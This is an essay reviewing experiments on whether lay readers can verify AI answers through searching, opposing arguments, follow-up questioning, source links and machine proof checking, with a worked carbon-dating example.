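Someone outside the field can hardly improve on a highly accurate system by searching. Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions and gets 37 wrong. If she recognised all 37 errors and found the right answer to 34% of those questions, she would correct about 13. Wrongly rejecting 14 of the 963 right answers would more than cancel that gain. Searching could still help her decide which answers to take to a specialist.

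The outsiders in GPQA had to find an answer from scratch, whereas the reader of an AI's explanation has specific claims to look up. Recchia and colleagues tested this easier task in their second study. They recruited 106 freelancers, most of whom had no professional experience in medicine or law, so the study is largely evidence about lay people, though well-educated ones. Over several weeks, each participant answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right in three quarters of cases, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

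Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research than just after reading it, even when it was wrong. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this. Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But those who received only GPT-4's answer ended up 74% accurate, when they would have been 75% accurate if they had accepted every answer without doing any research.

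Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for *any* of the AI's claims. In one question, for example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", which a reader could check in a dictionary. It also explained the words the translations shared. A reader who looked those up would have confirmed more of the explanation, and might have become more confident, without learning anything about which translation was better.

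Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In the Lojban example, two of the six questions were about the shared words. Across all the lists, experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time, no better than those without them. They moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers and less far towards its right ones.

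Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the pattern is what we would expect if seeing an AI's answer moves everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's own, raising poor researchers' scores and lowering good ones'. That would be a reason to do some searching before reading the explanation.

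How much searching helps also depends on the question. If we allow for lucky guesses, those ten people found the answers to about 46% of Recchia and colleagues' questions, while the outsiders in GPQA found the answers to only about 12% of theirs.

### Opposing arguments

Reading the case for the other answer might counteract the tendency to look for confirmation. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 lay participants questioned GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Across the whole study, participants ended with the right answer in 37.5% of cases where the AI was wrong (72 of 192) and in about 82% of cases where it was right (calculated from the overall accuracy of 71%).

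Participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer. In an exploratory comparison, they were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no corresponding loss when it was right. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant improvement, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the AI. Because the AI was usually right, the extra doubt was usually misplaced, and the probabilities participants gave were less accurate, on average, after they had read both arguments.

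Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested opposing arguments on harder material. High-school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The d′ values are calculated from the reported rates.

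| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning did this about as well, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. People who read both sides were, however, less ready to accept answers, whether right or wrong. That caution is valuable if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments,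 so a seven-point gap, such as the one between 54.2% and 46.9%, could easily be due to chance.

The arguments an AI gives against its own answers have another weakness when the AI is very accurate. If its answers are right 96% of the time, 96% of these arguments oppose a correct answer. A reader who can't assess their content can't tell which few to believe, and Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories showed how well a model can argue for a false position.

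### Further questions

A reader can also test the AI by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants advice on this, such as restarting the conversation and asking about specific facts again. The researchers then read the 72 conversations in which the AI's original answer was wrong but the participant reached the right one. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to detect. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by combining several replies, or did both. Most of the remaining 12 were slips or cases in which the participant had learned nothing useful. Skilful questioning therefore overcame the AI's error in about a fifth of the 192 cases where it made one.

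This method relies on the model contradicting itself, so Recchia and colleagues expect it to become less useful as models become more consistent.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging about conversation. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. They hired five people for each of two tasks, one on factual knowledge and one on reading comprehension, and found that people who could talk to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. The results exclude one person in each task who, without help, did far better than the others, because the experiment was meant to test people who lacked the relevant knowledge or skill.

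Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these conversations and found that longer ones were associated with lower accuracy on the factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. They found no such relationship for reading comprehension.

People probably ask more questions when the problem is hard for them, so this doesn't mean that asking more caused mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. That would make them more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone, even if no one detected an error in the AI's reasoning. This strategy would help less as models come to know more of what people know, and it would help least when readers are outside their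 own field.

People can become more confident in an answer after questioning ChatGPT further, even when the answer doesn't improve. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people with varying experience of language models used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. They then answered the same questions again, with suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept their earlier answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they changed from a wrong answer to the right one, but in two of these ChatGPT had itself given the right answer the second time. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some participants said they had become more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer.

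### Opening the sources

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults, so this is also evidence about lay people. Each person answered eight two-option questions about little-known facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The answers came with or without a written explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

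| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, and such questions tend to have plausible wrong answers. Explanations made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers. Sources on their own raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. People accepted wrong answers that had both an explanation and sources almost as often as wrong answers that had neither, although the analysis did not establish that explanations weaken the effect of sources.

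Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time and accepted the AI's wrong answer the other 63%. Those who ignored the sources were right 24.2% of the time. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

The sources were also unusually good. All existed and were relevant, and the researchers found that they tended to be accurate. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a reason to believe an answer, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. Anyone who judges answers this way can be misled by an invented reference, as Mata's lawyers were by invented court decisions.

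Professionals often fail to check references even in their own field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, to evaluate an AI's answers about papers they had written themselves. The AI was a small, older model that could run on a laboratory's own computers, and it often made up parts of references. All ten experts noticed that it had misinterpreted something in their papers, but only one set out to check the citations. Others found errors by chance, such as one who saw a mistake in their own name.

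The experts then went through the answers again with a checklist of possible errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report eight experts in their table who found invented citation details at this stage, but only five in their text. Either way, a simple reminder helped experts with decades of experience find errors they had missed. They may have skipped the citations the first time because they were short of time or didn't know that language models invent them.

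Checking an AI's sources is promising for readers outside their field, because they can find out whether a paper exists and who wrote it without specialist knowledge. They can often also see whether the paper makes the claim that the AI attributes to it. It is harder to judge whether the claim applies to the case at hand. A real source that seems to support a wrong answer may do more harm than an invented one. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, most of the physicians who believed they had found such support gave up a correct diagnosis.

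### Contradictions and answers to another question

Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions might account for part of the difference.

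None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so in this small set a contradiction was a reliable sign of a wrong answer. Yet about seven in ten readers who were given a self-contradictory explanation accepted its answer. Reading more carefully would have helped them, but not with the nine wrong explanations that were consistent.

An explanation can be consistent and still wrong about the main point. One of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experts asked what a diffractive optic is. The AI replied that it modifies light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert pointed out that these devices work by diffraction, which is a different process. An outsider might have wondered why the explanation never mentioned diffraction, but could easily have assumed that "diffractive" was a technical name whose origin had been forgotten.

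Outsiders have a better chance of noticing that an explanation answers a different question from the one they asked. The same expert asked how diffractive optics are made and received a mostly true account of their properties and uses, with nothing about how they are made. A reader can see this by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing any optics. Even so, only one of the ten experts noticed an error of this kind without the checklist, and two more did with it.

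### Answers that anyone can verify

With some answers, the reader can verify the result directly and ignore the explanation. One example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y).

We can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant from the rates at which the outputs change. For this rule, it equals 1 everywhere. The rule also has an inverse of the same kind, (x, y) → (x − y², y), which recovers the original numbers. According to the conjecture, such an inverse exists whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a three-dimensional counterexample found with Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and noted that it is extremely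 quick to verify.

A reader can check a counterexample like this in two steps. The first is to calculate the determinant and confirm that it is constant. The second is to enter two different points and confirm that the rule gives the same output for both, which means no inverse can exist. A chemist with algebra software could do this in minutes. The check does not depend on how the AI found the rule, or on whether its account of the discovery is clear, confused or false.

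The conclusion of a long proof depends on every step. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and, as Retraction Watch reported, withdrew three the next day over a sign error. A wrong sign doesn't make a proof harder to read, so a reader who doesn't redo the calculations will usually miss it. We can't infer the error rate for the whole collection from the three withdrawals, because one day is too short for people to examine 722 manuscripts.

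About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics. To use a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. The program tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones under fixed logical rules. If a wrong sign breaks the argument, the program rejects the proof. A reader who sees the proof pass can rely on the theorem without following the proof or trusting the AI that wrote it.

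Someone must still confirm that the formal theorem means the same thing as the prose statement. Suppose someone formalizes the unit-distance theorem for a list of n points but forgets to require that the points all be different. Half of the list could then repeat one point, and the other half a second point one unit away. This gives n²/4 pairs at unit distance, far more than the real theorem guarantees. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not answer Erdős's question.

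Reordering a few words can have the same effect. In the real theorem, one fixed δ > 0 works for infinitely many n, and the number of pairs is at least n^(1+δ) for each of them. If the formal version allowed a different δ for each n, the number of pairs would only have to be greater than n. Nine points in a square grid already meet that condition, with 12 such pairs.

A geometer could catch both mistakes, because the theorem mentions only points and distances, even though its proof uses number fields. Machine checking therefore lets outsiders concentrate on the statement, which may well belong to their own field. If the statement uses concepts from another field, a specialist has to read it. Lean can also list any unproved steps or extra assumptions in the code, and the reader should check that there are none.

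A proof checker doesn't check the accompanying prose, so an AI could still misdescribe the idea behind a correct proof. Most fields have nothing like a proof checker. An engineer can run a program written by an AI, but will learn only how it behaves in the cases tested. No software can certify every step from a photograph of a mole to a diagnosis.

### Sorting one explanation

Most explanations mix claims that an outsider can check with claims that only a specialist can judge. Suppose a historian of medieval law wants to know whether a charter dated 1250 is genuine or a forgery from the 1850s. She gives an AI the results of a carbon-14 test on the parchment, which is made of animal skin. Carbon-14 is a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after an animal dies. The AI concludes that the charter is genuine, and she sorts the claims in its explanation as follows.

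| Claim in the explanation | Who or what can settle it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The parchment has kept 91% of its original carbon-14. | Herself | Compares the figure with the laboratory's report |
| The animal therefore died about 780 years ago. | Herself | Repeats the calculation: 5,730 × log₂(1/0.91) ≈ 780 |
| The scribe used iron-gall ink, which was common in the thirteenth century. | Herself | Asks whether the claim helps to tell a genuine charter from a forgery |
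| The charter is therefore genuine. | Herself | Asks whether this follows from the other claims |
| Half of any carbon-14 decays in 5,730 years. | A source | Looks up the figure |
| A study of dated parchments found the method accurate to within 40 years. | A source | Finds the study and reads what it tested |
| Cleaning removed all contamination from the sample. | A specialist | Asks someone who dates parchment |

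The arithmetic is right and gives a date close to 1250. The claim about the ink fails the deletion test, because people still used iron-gall ink in the nineteenth century and a forger could have used it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the date is only for the skin and a forger could have written on an old blank sheet. Even if all the other claims are true, they show only that the parchment is old enough for the charter to be genuine.

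When she looks up the decay rate, she finds that the AI's figure is correct. If she stopped there, she would trust the explanation more and miss something it leaves out. If she searched for how laboratories date parchment, rather than for the AI's claims, she would learn that the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied over the centuries and that laboratories correct for this using tree rings of known age. She therefore needs the laboratory's corrected range of dates instead of the AI's 780 years.

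She can't judge whether the cleaning removed all the wax, but she can calculate how much any leftover wax would change the date. Parchment from the 1850s would have kept about 98% of its carbon-14. Paraffin wax has none left because it comes from petroleum, which is too old. If 7% of the carbon in the sample came from wax, the measured figure would fall from 98% to about 91%, making the nineteenth-century parchment appear medieval.

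She can now ask a specialist whether someone might have treated the parchment with wax, and whether the laboratory's cleaning would have removed the wax. She should ask before she mentions the AI's conclusion, so that the specialist doesn't begin by looking for reasons to agree.
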